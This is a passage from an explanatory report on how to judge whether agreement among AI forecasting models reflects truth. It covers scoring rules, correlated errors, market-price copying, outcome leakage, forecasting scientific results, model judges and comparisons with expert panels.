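Error here is the Brier score, and diversity is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. In the example of the bills, the average error is 0.21. C and D each lie 20 points from their average on half the bills, so diversity is half of 0.2², or 0.02. The average forecast scores 0.21 − 0.02 = 0.19, as before. For A and B, diversity is 0.0001, so averaging barely reduces the error.

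Diversity doesn't depend on the outcome, so a researcher can calculate it before the event. It shows how much lower the average forecast's error will be than the models' average error. The researcher still needs the outcome to calculate that average error and judge whether the models are accurate.

Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more. They tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 from the combination lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding the specially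 trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other.

The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals. They also gathered the evidence in advance and put it into fixed prompts. This makes the comparison between models fair but removes the differences that would arise if each model searched for itself.

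Diversity helps only if it comes with accuracy. A model that adds random noise to its forecasts increases the group's diversity but increases the average error by more. In the summer FutureEval round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored −0.3.

A study of the 2026 football World Cup found even less diversity. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in all 104 matches before kick-off. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, and no difference between two models was statistically significant. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on the typical model's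 score by only 0.0047.

A correlation that high can arise without shared error. Some matches have an obvious favourite, so even two bookmakers working independently would probably have highly correlated odds. The small gain from averaging is more informative, because it shows that each model's forecasts added little information about these matches to the others'.

### A correlation that includes the outcome

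*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, makes the stronger claim that GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro amount to a single oracle with some noise. Spiro asked the three models to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, then correlated the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) of each pair of models. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77.

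The conclusion does not follow, because both errors contain the same outcome. Take two forecasters whose answers have nothing to do with each other or with the events. Suppose half the events happen and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.04, a typical spread of 20 points around the mean:

- The outcomes have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.
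- The errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.25.
- The correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.29 = 0.86.

Two sets of random numbers would therefore show a higher correlation than the real models did.

For forecasters with some skill, the baseline correlation between errors is lower but still far above zero. Suppose two forecasters give 70% on average to events that happen and 30% to events that don't, with a variance of 0.06 within each group and no correlation between their forecasts within either group. Their errors average −0.3 for events that happen and +0.3 for events that don't, so the covariance of their errors is 0.09. The variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, which makes the correlation 0.60. A correlation of 0.77 would require the forecasts to correlate at about 0.4 within each group. Spiro's models may well have some correlation of that kind, but 0.77 greatly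 overstates it.

Researchers can measure convergence better by splitting the questions into events that happened and events that didn't, then correlating the two models' forecasts within each group. The outcome is constant within a group, so it can't create a correlation. Two models that have nothing in common except their success at predicting the outcome will score about zero.

Even this measure needs a comparison with people. Two careful forecasters who read the same news will both give higher probabilities to the events that looked likely, including some that never happened. Their forecasts will correlate within each group of events even if neither copied the other or reasoned badly. The measure would suggest that models are unusually alike only if their forecasts correlated more than people's do. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range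 from a 2014 paper instead of calculating it from the same questions. A fair comparison would apply the same statistic to individual people's forecasts on those questions. The Metaculus community's median would be unsuitable because combining many people's forecasts removes much of their individual noise.

All three models in Spiro's data overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shows a shared error, a lean towards "yes", without relying on a correlation. Averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove it.

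### Agreeing with the market

Many of the questions put to AI forecasters are also traded on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 60%. The price combines the traders' judgments, and it is usually hard to forecast more accurately than the market does.

A price is also easy to copy. If five models search the web, find the same odds and report numbers close to them, they will agree closely and forecast well without judging anything independently. In the football study, models with web search mentioned odds or markets in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it. Two hours before kick-off, the best model with search scored 0.497 and the bookmakers scored 0.498. The headline correlation between models is an average that includes forecasts made without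 search, so shared odds can't account for all of it.

ForecastBench includes the market price in its own prompts, and the superforecasters saw it too. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated that price would score 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

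Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that these two deserve a test without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the intended standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had already done well on the same leaderboard. Forecasts that resemble the price don't prove copying, since a good forecaster may reach a similar number independently.

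A more direct test is to blend a model's forecasts with the price and check whether the blend is more accurate than the price alone. If it is, the forecasts contain information that the price didn't reflect. Alur and colleagues tried this on 1,610 questions from 322 markets in politics, economics and technology, with the price hidden from their system. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did so in *ForecastGym*, published in November, with four newer models on 144 questions from September 2026, mostly about sport and culture.

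| Brier score | Alur and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| Blend | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Weight on the AI forecast | about one third | one fifth |

In the first study, the AI forecasts were less accurate than the price, but adding them to the price still improved accuracy, while in the second they added nothing. The studies differed in both their questions and their AI systems. Alur and colleagues let each of ten agents plan its own searches, whereas Tao and colleagues gave all four models the same recorded search results so that only the model would vary. Whether AI forecasts add to a price probably depends more on what the system finds than on how it reasons.

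Other results in *ForecastGym* support that view. Averaged together, the four models were as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination. Tao and colleagues used another model to diagnose the largest gaps and attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing public information as to misreading. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by only 0.027 on the same evidence.

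In one case, the shared evidence misled every model. Before Norway's central bank decided on interest rates in September 2026, all four models became less confident of a rise as their notes focused on softer inflation. The market price moved the other way, and the bank raised rates.

Market prices are a better standard at some times than at others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with the prices of 150 markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing the models the price. Of the ten models with web search, four were more accurate than the price just after opening, but all ten were much less accurate than the price just before closing. The study gives no confidence intervals. A plausible reason for the change is that few people have traded at the start, so the early price contains little information. Models that come to agree with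 a price over the life of a market may therefore be following a standard that is itself improving.

Showing a model the market price can make its forecasts more accurate but less independent. When Tao and colleagues revealed the price to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its disagreement with the market fell by about half and its Brier score improved by 0.018. This helps someone who wants the best forecast, but someone who wants to know whether several models support the market's view should collect the models' forecasts before they see the price and keep odds out of their search results.

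### Leaked outcomes

Scoring works only if the models didn't already know what happened. Researchers often ask about past events because they can score the answers immediately, but the models may have already seen those answers, as with anchor questions. This is a particular problem when studying agreement, because models that have all seen the result will agree and be right, just as if they had reached the truth by good judgment.

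Many studies try to keep outcomes out of the models' search results by filtering out pages published after a chosen date. Tao and colleagues tested three of these filters on 60 questions after the outcomes were known. For 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the filter, the remaining results still came close to stating the answer. Some pages have no date, and others keep their old date after an update, as when a match preview becomes a report of the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with the filtered results that revealed the most, and 0.224 with results the researchers had recorded before the events.

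Leakage is not always this severe. Alur and colleagues checked 502 records of their system's searches by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained information from after the cut-off date. Removing every answer that their automatic check flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, judged that 17% to 27% of filtered results leaked. Tao's questions were mostly about sport and culture, where websites publish results quickly and often on the same page as the preview. The two studies also used different search services, so neither estimate applies to forecasting research in general.

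*TimeSeek* also relied on date filters, so leaked search results may explain some of the models' early lead over the market. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 beat the early market price by an even wider margin with search switched off.

Removing questions whose answers may have leaked can distort a study of agreement. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were correct and more than 95% confident, which applied to 154 of the 568 questions. Some of these may have been easy questions that the models forecast correctly without leaked information. Dropping all the flagged questions removes cases where the models agreed and were right but keeps every case where they agreed and were wrong, so shared mistakes look more common than they were.

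The safest method is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as ForecastBench, FutureEval and the football study do. *ForecastGym* instead records search results in advance and lets models read them later, so researchers can compare several models on identical evidence. A model released after the events may still have learned the outcomes in training, so Tao and colleagues ranked only models available before the questions opened.

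### Questions that take too long

Some predictions cannot be scored for years. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines as late as 2050. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026.

Questions that resolve early are a biased sample. "Will this happen before 2050?" can resolve as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve as "no" only at the deadline, unless the event becomes impossible. If researchers score only the resolved questions, forecasters who tend to say "yes" will look better than they are. Three models that agree on "yes" could appear to have converged on the truth because the questions they got wrong are still open. Researchers can reduce this bias by writing questions with near deadlines, or by waiting until every question with the same deadline has resolved.

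Another way to avoid the wait is to score forecasts against the current market price. Alur and colleagues did this with 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open. Their system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without it. They treat closeness to the price as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable for a busy market. But the method measures convergence on the market price and can't show whether that price is right, so a model that copied the price would get a perfect score, while one that correctly spotted a pricing error would lose points.

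Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other even on distant questions without a prediction market, but forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. A model's calibration on questions that resolve soon is some evidence of how far to trust it on questions that resolve later. This evidence is weak for events decades away, because knowing this week's news helps little in predicting them.

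### When rising agreement is an improvement

Models can converge on the probability of a future event without being certain that it will happen. If every model had all the public information and used it perfectly, they would all give the same probability, which could be 70%. To test whether real models have reached that point, a researcher can collect the events that all of them put at about 70% and count how many happened. If the consensus is well calibrated, between about 61 and 79 of 100 unrelated events should happen, so detecting small errors takes far more questions.

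Reporting average error and diversity separately helps when comparing generations of models. Suppose a panel of older models has an average Brier score of 0.200 and a diversity of 0.020, so its average forecast scores 0.180. A panel of newer models has an average score of 0.190 and a diversity of 0.005, so its average forecast scores 0.185. The typical newer model is more accurate, which helps someone who consults one chatbot, but the newer models also agree more, so someone who averages several gets a slightly worse forecast.

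Models can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. In *ForecastGym*, the four models differed less in the last days before an event than they had a week earlier, but the Brier score of their average forecast, which measures how far it was from the outcome, barely changed.

As with anchor questions, a fair comparison of older and newer models needs new questions for both. The older models also need the same current evidence as the newer ones. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the newer models' more recent knowledge for better judgment.

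## Can open scientific questions be scored in the same way?

The scoring rules for forecasts work on any question that gets a clear answer, but open scientific questions often don't. For example, nobody knows when the evidence will be good enough to answer "Does fasting lengthen human life?" Scientists may disagree about whether a particular trial settles the question, and the answer may turn out to be that fasting adds a few months for some people.

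Researchers therefore usually replace the broad question with a narrower one that a single experiment or paper answers. They can score a forecast of how many months of life fasting added in one trial, even if scientists still disagree about what the trial proves.

### Forecasting results before they appear

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) outlines a strict forward-looking design, but its own test uses papers that already existed. In that design, researchers would fix and date the model, prompts, background material and forecasts before collecting the papers to be predicted, then score the forecasts by rules they had announced in advance.

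The usual shortcut is to test models on results published after their training data ends. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect with web search switched off. Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, so that effects on different outcomes could be compared. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a crude guess that used the average effect in the other papers. The crude guess was already close because most effects were small.

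Vivalt also tested calibration on numerical answers. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83% of the results, while those from the oldest model, GPT-5.1, contained 65%.

Recently published results no longer test prediction once a model has trained on them. *SciPredict* (2026) used papers published after March 2025 and found severe calibration failures in the models it tested. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April 2026, so it may include many of those papers.

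Unpublished experiments avoid this problem. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory results and 100 from recent papers. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can search, write code and run calculations) ranks a set of experiments by their measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction under different conditions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The paper tests twelve models in thirteen setups.

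On the published tasks, the agents' rankings correlated on average at 0.33 with the measurements and at 0.52 with one another. If two rankings shared only the true order, they would correlate at about 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11, or somewhat more because some tasks were easier for every model. Most of the agreement must therefore have another source. Tu and colleagues trace part of it to a shared rule of thumb, that an outcome rises or falls steadily with a condition such as temperature. Where the experiments differed in such a condition, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed the order of that condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings.

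The published tasks probably make this habit look worse than it is. The researchers left out experiments with a simple steady trend and chose most of the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They did not use model scores to choose the unpublished experiments, and the results on those depended heavily on the question. All thirteen setups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by conductivity. When the agents ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand, the twelve setups with a score got between −0.55 and 0.07, so most rankings were partly reversed.

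The agents also tended to overestimate how well their rankings would score. In 63 reports that stated an expected score, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49.

### Forecasting which advances will happen

In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked a broader question: can models tell which advances are coming? They collected 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and a second model, Grok-3, removed faulty ones. The remaining 17,429 questions were of four types:

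- Will this result appear by a given date?
- Which of four methods will achieve it?
- What method would you propose?
- In which month will it appear?

The table shows results for advances that appeared after each model's training data ended. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

| Model | Will it appear? | Which method? | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 6.5 months late |
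| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 4 months late |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | |

Accuracy on methods, averaged over the models, ranged from 48% in chemistry to 65% in environmental science. Accuracy on whether a result would appear was close to chance in every field. Date forecasts were best for AI and worst for chemistry. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4 did best, but its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching what the scientists did. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about science without being able to forecast it.

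The near-chance results are weaker evidence for this than they look because of how the researchers built the yes/no questions. The "yes" questions restate a published finding, and the "no" questions are versions of it that a model altered. For example, one study found that certain compounds strengthen the pain relief of opioids in mice without increasing side effects on breathing. In the altered version, the compounds do not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both questions wrong. The "no" questions don't come from research that somebody tried and failed to complete, and those failures are what a forecaster of science would most need to foresee.

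GPT-5.4 also did little better when it could look up the answers, scoring only 60% on a sample of these questions with unrestricted web search. In one case it found the right paper but missed a condition about particle size that the altered question had added. It scored about as badly on papers published before its training data ended. Careful reading of small changes in wording therefore seems to matter a good deal in this part of the test. However, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o were right on 73% of the yes/no questions about 100 AI advances, compared with 52.5% for the model. The people answered after the papers had come out, and some may have known the results despite being told to skip any they recognised.

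The way the advances were selected also partly explains the late dates. Suppose 100 advances will appear at an even rate over ten years. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should predict five years for each. If the forecaster is tested only on the ten that appear in the first year, the predictions will be four and a half years late on average. The set that Wu and colleagues used contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so every advance counted in its results appeared within about seven months of that cutoff.

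Wu and colleagues also asked questions whose answers did not yet exist, to see how far the models agreed. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%. They asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. One event proves little, but before May the models' agreement would have looked like evidence that reaching 83% would take longer.

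### The chance that a claim is true and the chance of settling it

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a model's confidence in its own ability to solve open problems. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes with the methods of calculus. Each had to be one that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and the model had to state its chance for each. It then worked on them until the start of September.

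The researchers excluded eight conjectures that were already resolved when the model gave its forecasts and five with faulty statements. For the remaining 87, the model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
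| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities may still have been useful for choosing problems, though this is uncertain. Across random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model assigned the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the 71% figure ran from 41% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected from chance.

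The model forecast its chance of settling each conjecture, not the chance that the conjecture was true. For example, it gave itself a 55% chance of settling a conjecture about a class of surfaces, then found a counterexample. That counts as a success because the forecast covered both proof and disproof. If 55% had been the probability that the conjecture was true, the same outcome would have counted against the forecast. The model's failures also don't show whether the conjectures are true. Others settled three of the 87 conjectures after the forecasts, which brings the number with known answers to 12. Researchers could have scored the model's credences on those 12 if they had also asked for them.

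A study comparing several models would be misleading if it confused the probability a model gives that a conjecture is true with the probability it gives of settling the conjecture itself. Two models might both give themselves a 60% chance of settling a conjecture but disagree about the mathematics, because one predicts a proof and the other a refutation. Two other models might both give a 95% probability that a conjecture is true and differ only in their estimates of their own ability, with one giving itself a 60% chance of proving it and the other 5%.

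### Deciding whether a problem is solved

In mathematics, a computer can often check the answers. Khaitan and colleagues had every solution checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet include. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people or other software must check that the statement matches the question mathematicians meant. Khaitan and colleagues did not count two of the model's solutions, which worked only because the researchers had left a condition out of the problem. In one, they had forgotten to rule out zero as the value of a parameter, and at zero the equation holds for every function.

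Many arguments in mathematics and physics have no such formal version. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 unsolved problems from the research literature and had seven models work on them for up to 12 hours each. Four models then judged every answer without a reference solution. Each judge first listed what a solution would have to establish, then checked the assumptions and the decisive steps. It could call an answer solved, unsolved or partial, and graded partial answers as trivial progress, substantial progress or a breakthrough. About nine in ten reviews ended in "partial", so the grades matter more than the count of solutions for comparing most answers.

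| Answers by | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

*Problems judged solved, out of 82*

All four judges ranked GPT-6 Astra first, but they differed on how many problems it had solved. They all accepted the same eight of its answers and disagreed about another seven. Of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, the only judge from OpenAI, accepted the most answers from both OpenAI models and the fewest from the other five models. The counts can't show whether it favours answers that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found for other judge models, or is better at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones.

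Li and colleagues point out that the judges may also share errors. One submitted answer contains a small example of a shared error. Kimi K3 wrote a program to count certain patterns on a surface and a second program to check the first. The programs gave the same result because both used the same wrong convention, and only a separate mathematical identity revealed the mistake. Li and colleagues recommend that experts check a sample of answers, including those that all four judges accepted, without knowing which model wrote each one.

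### The questions that get settled first

Even with good judges, researchers can only score questions that scientists have settled, and these are not typical of open questions. Suppose a model answers 100 open questions and gives each answer an 80% chance of being right. Within two years, scientists settle 20 of them, mostly the easier ones. The model is right on seven in eight of the easier questions but only half of the harder ones.

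| | Easier questions | Right | Harder questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled within two years | 16 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Still open | 8 | 7 | 72 | 36 | 43 of 80 (54%) |

The model's calibration looks perfect on the settled questions, but it is far too confident on the other 80, and nobody can see this yet because those questions are still open. If five models had the same strengths and weaknesses, they could agree equally often on both groups, and their good record on the settled questions would make their answers to the open ones seem more credible than they should.

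The first answers to open scientific questions tend to be "yes", as with forecasts that have distant deadlines. One convincing fossil would show that microbes once lived on Mars, but a rock sample without fossils would not show that they never did.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having people rate each question's difficulty in advance, then reporting calibration separately for easier and harder questions. In the example, this would show that the model was right on only two of the four harder questions, which is a useful warning, but four cases are too few to prove anything. A better solution is to choose questions that a planned experiment will answer whatever the result. Registered studies come close to this, but some questions still drop out. Vivalt used models to write 14,103 questions from the registered plans, and only 1,459 reached the main analysis. The rest had no closely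 matching result in the published papers or failed a later check. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast.

### When everyone already expects the answer

P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nearly all specialists believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

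The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe P ≠ NP but disagree about how close a proof is. After a run of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), saw no good approach and stood by an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

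If ten models each gave P ≠ NP a 97% chance, they might only be repeating what specialists think. That would be sensible, since specialists have good reasons for their view, but the ten answers would add nothing to it. If P ≠ NP were later proved, the models would score well, but so would anyone who had repeated the usual opinion, so the score would not show that the models had added anything.

Conjectures that turn out to be false are more informative, because mathematicians usually expect the conjectures they propose to be true. While preparing its list, the model that Khaitan and colleagues studied refuted a conjecture that a weighted measure of surface area stays below 2 for every convex shape, in any number of dimensions. The measure exceeds 2 for a suitable cube in nine dimensions. A model that had rated this conjecture doubtful beforehand, and was right about similar ones, would have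 shown that it was not just repeating mathematicians' expectations.

Suppose experts give each of 100 conjectures a 90% chance of being true, and 90 turn out to be. One group of models agrees on 90% for every conjecture. A second group agrees on 97.5% for 80 of them, of which 78 are true, and on 60% for the other 20, of which 12 are true. The models within each group agree perfectly, and both groups are perfectly calibrated. But the first group has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the experts, while the second has a better score of 0.068 because it identified the conjectures that were most likely to fail.

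On open scientific questions, models would be converging on the truth if they came to share credences that later results supported, across many questions whose answers experts did not already expect. To test this, researchers have to record expert opinion on the day the models answer, because anyone who reconstructs it after a discovery is likely to remember the result as less surprising than it was.

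## Can a panel of experts stand in for the missing answer?

When no event or experiment will settle a question soon, researchers can ask specialists and compare their answers with the models'. The panel's answers show what the specialists believe and how much they disagree. Suppose ten toxicologists estimate the chance that a food additive causes cancer, and their answers range from 10% to 70%. A model that answers 31% may be close to the middle of the panel, but researchers still can't tell whether it is right.

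### How panels are built

The best-known way to question a panel is the Delphi method, which RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

- Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
- A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments.
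- The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Anonymity keeps forceful members from dominating, but *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of consensus. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) adds that the push for consensus can pull answers towards an average and hide the conditions and dissent behind them. First-round estimates therefore record how much experts differ better than later ones do.

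Standing surveys collect experts' answers without a group discussion. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly sends statements about economic policy to fixed panels of academic economists in the United States and Europe, and to a panel of finance specialists. Each panelist answers on a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rates their confidence from 1 to 10.

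Delphi and the Clark Center's surveys normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, instead weights experts by their results on questions with known answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. Over 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while an overconfident one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so an expert must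 be both calibrated and informative to earn a high weight.

The known questions in Cooke's model work like anchor questions and are just as hard to match to the open ones.

### Distance and spread

Suppose the ten toxicologists answer 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 32, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and three models answer 30, 31 and 33%.

| | Ten experts | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 31% | 31% |
| Average distance from the median of the other experts | 16.2 points | 1.3 points |
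| Standard deviation | 19.7 points | 1.5 points |

The models' median matches the panel's exactly. To test whether a model is closer to the panel than a typical expert is, a researcher removes one expert at a time and measures how far that expert and the model each are from the median of the other nine. Otherwise the experts would have an unfair advantage, because each expert's answer helps set the median. By this measure, the models are much closer than the typical expert. But the standard deviation of their answers is only 8% of the experts'. Even the three toxicologists closest to one another span seven points, while the models span three. Someone who consulted only the models would think that specialists roughly agreed on 30%.

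*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the method of removing one expert at a time into a formal test. Each person is left out in turn, and a model passes if, in at least half of these comparisons, it represents the remaining people better than the person left out does, after an adjustment for the model's lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a successor, checked a similar test on 300 items with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people were right on 94% of those items, so the check is weak evidence of how well the test works on contested questions, and *AltRA-Test* warns against using the test when human agreement is very low.

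A model can pass such a test without being a better expert than the people it beat. An answer near the middle is closer to the rest of the panel than most individual answers are, even if the expert at 70% turns out to be right.

Comparisons with experts can also unintentionally overstate how well a model does. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model's ratings correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. These figures aren't comparable, because averaging 16 people removes much of their individual noise. If every pair of experts correlated at 0.158, one expert would correlate with the average of the other 15 at about 0.34. The model still did better than that, but the gap is about a third smaller.

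Disagreeing as much as experts do is not enough either, because models may disagree about different questions. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compared models with experts at identifying the values people expressed in interviews. Most models came close to the experts' average ratings but were worse at reproducing which values the experts disagreed about. *Same Text, Different Numbers* found that when models disagreed about a company's earnings call, financial analysts' later forecasts were no more divided than usual.

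### A simulated panel of security experts

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether models could replace the people in a Delphi study. They gave five copies of one model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had them make estimates, read a summary and revise. One panel used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and another used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

They repeated a workshop for cybersecurity specialists from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The specialists estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. The fastest human teams had solved the five exercises in between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours, and the specialists were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI.

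The specialists worked in two groups, Panel A and Panel B, which differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The simulated GPT-5.1 panel was 5.0 points from Panel A and the Opus panel was 12.8 points from it, so both were closer to Panel A than Panel B was.

The models appear to be further from Panel B than from Panel A, so whether they agreed with the experts depends on which panel a researcher chooses. Given its distance from Panel A, the GPT-5.1 panel must have been between 11.6 and 21.6 points from Panel B. Panel B's estimates were generally lower than Panel A's and the Opus panel's were generally higher, so the Opus panel was probably almost 30 points from Panel B.

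The two human panels are also a weak standard. Nine specialists took part, two left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. With so few people, the 16.6-point gap may come more from each group's membership and discussion than from a real division in the field.

The models differed most from the human panels on an exercise called Unbreakable, where the models put the chance of success at 51% to 61% and the panels put it at 30% to 39%. Some specialists had said the exercise was easier than its published solving time suggested. Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap, in which case the models gave that time too much weight.

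In two further comparisons, on ransomware and on sea-level rise, the models agreed with the human panels on most quantities. The largest gaps were on distant dates and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. One persistent gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent when Lorenz and Fritz reworded it.

The professional roles made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical "superforecaster" roles, the estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. The panels built on the two models must have differed from each other by more than that, at least 7.8 points, given their distances from Panel A. Five roles played by one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people with different training and experience.

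### Finance chiefs

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had much better data on spread. Every quarter, Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ask chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers took 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025 and had GPT-5.4 play the CFO of each company on the date of the survey. They gave the model a profile of the company and, where available, the CFO's earlier answers.

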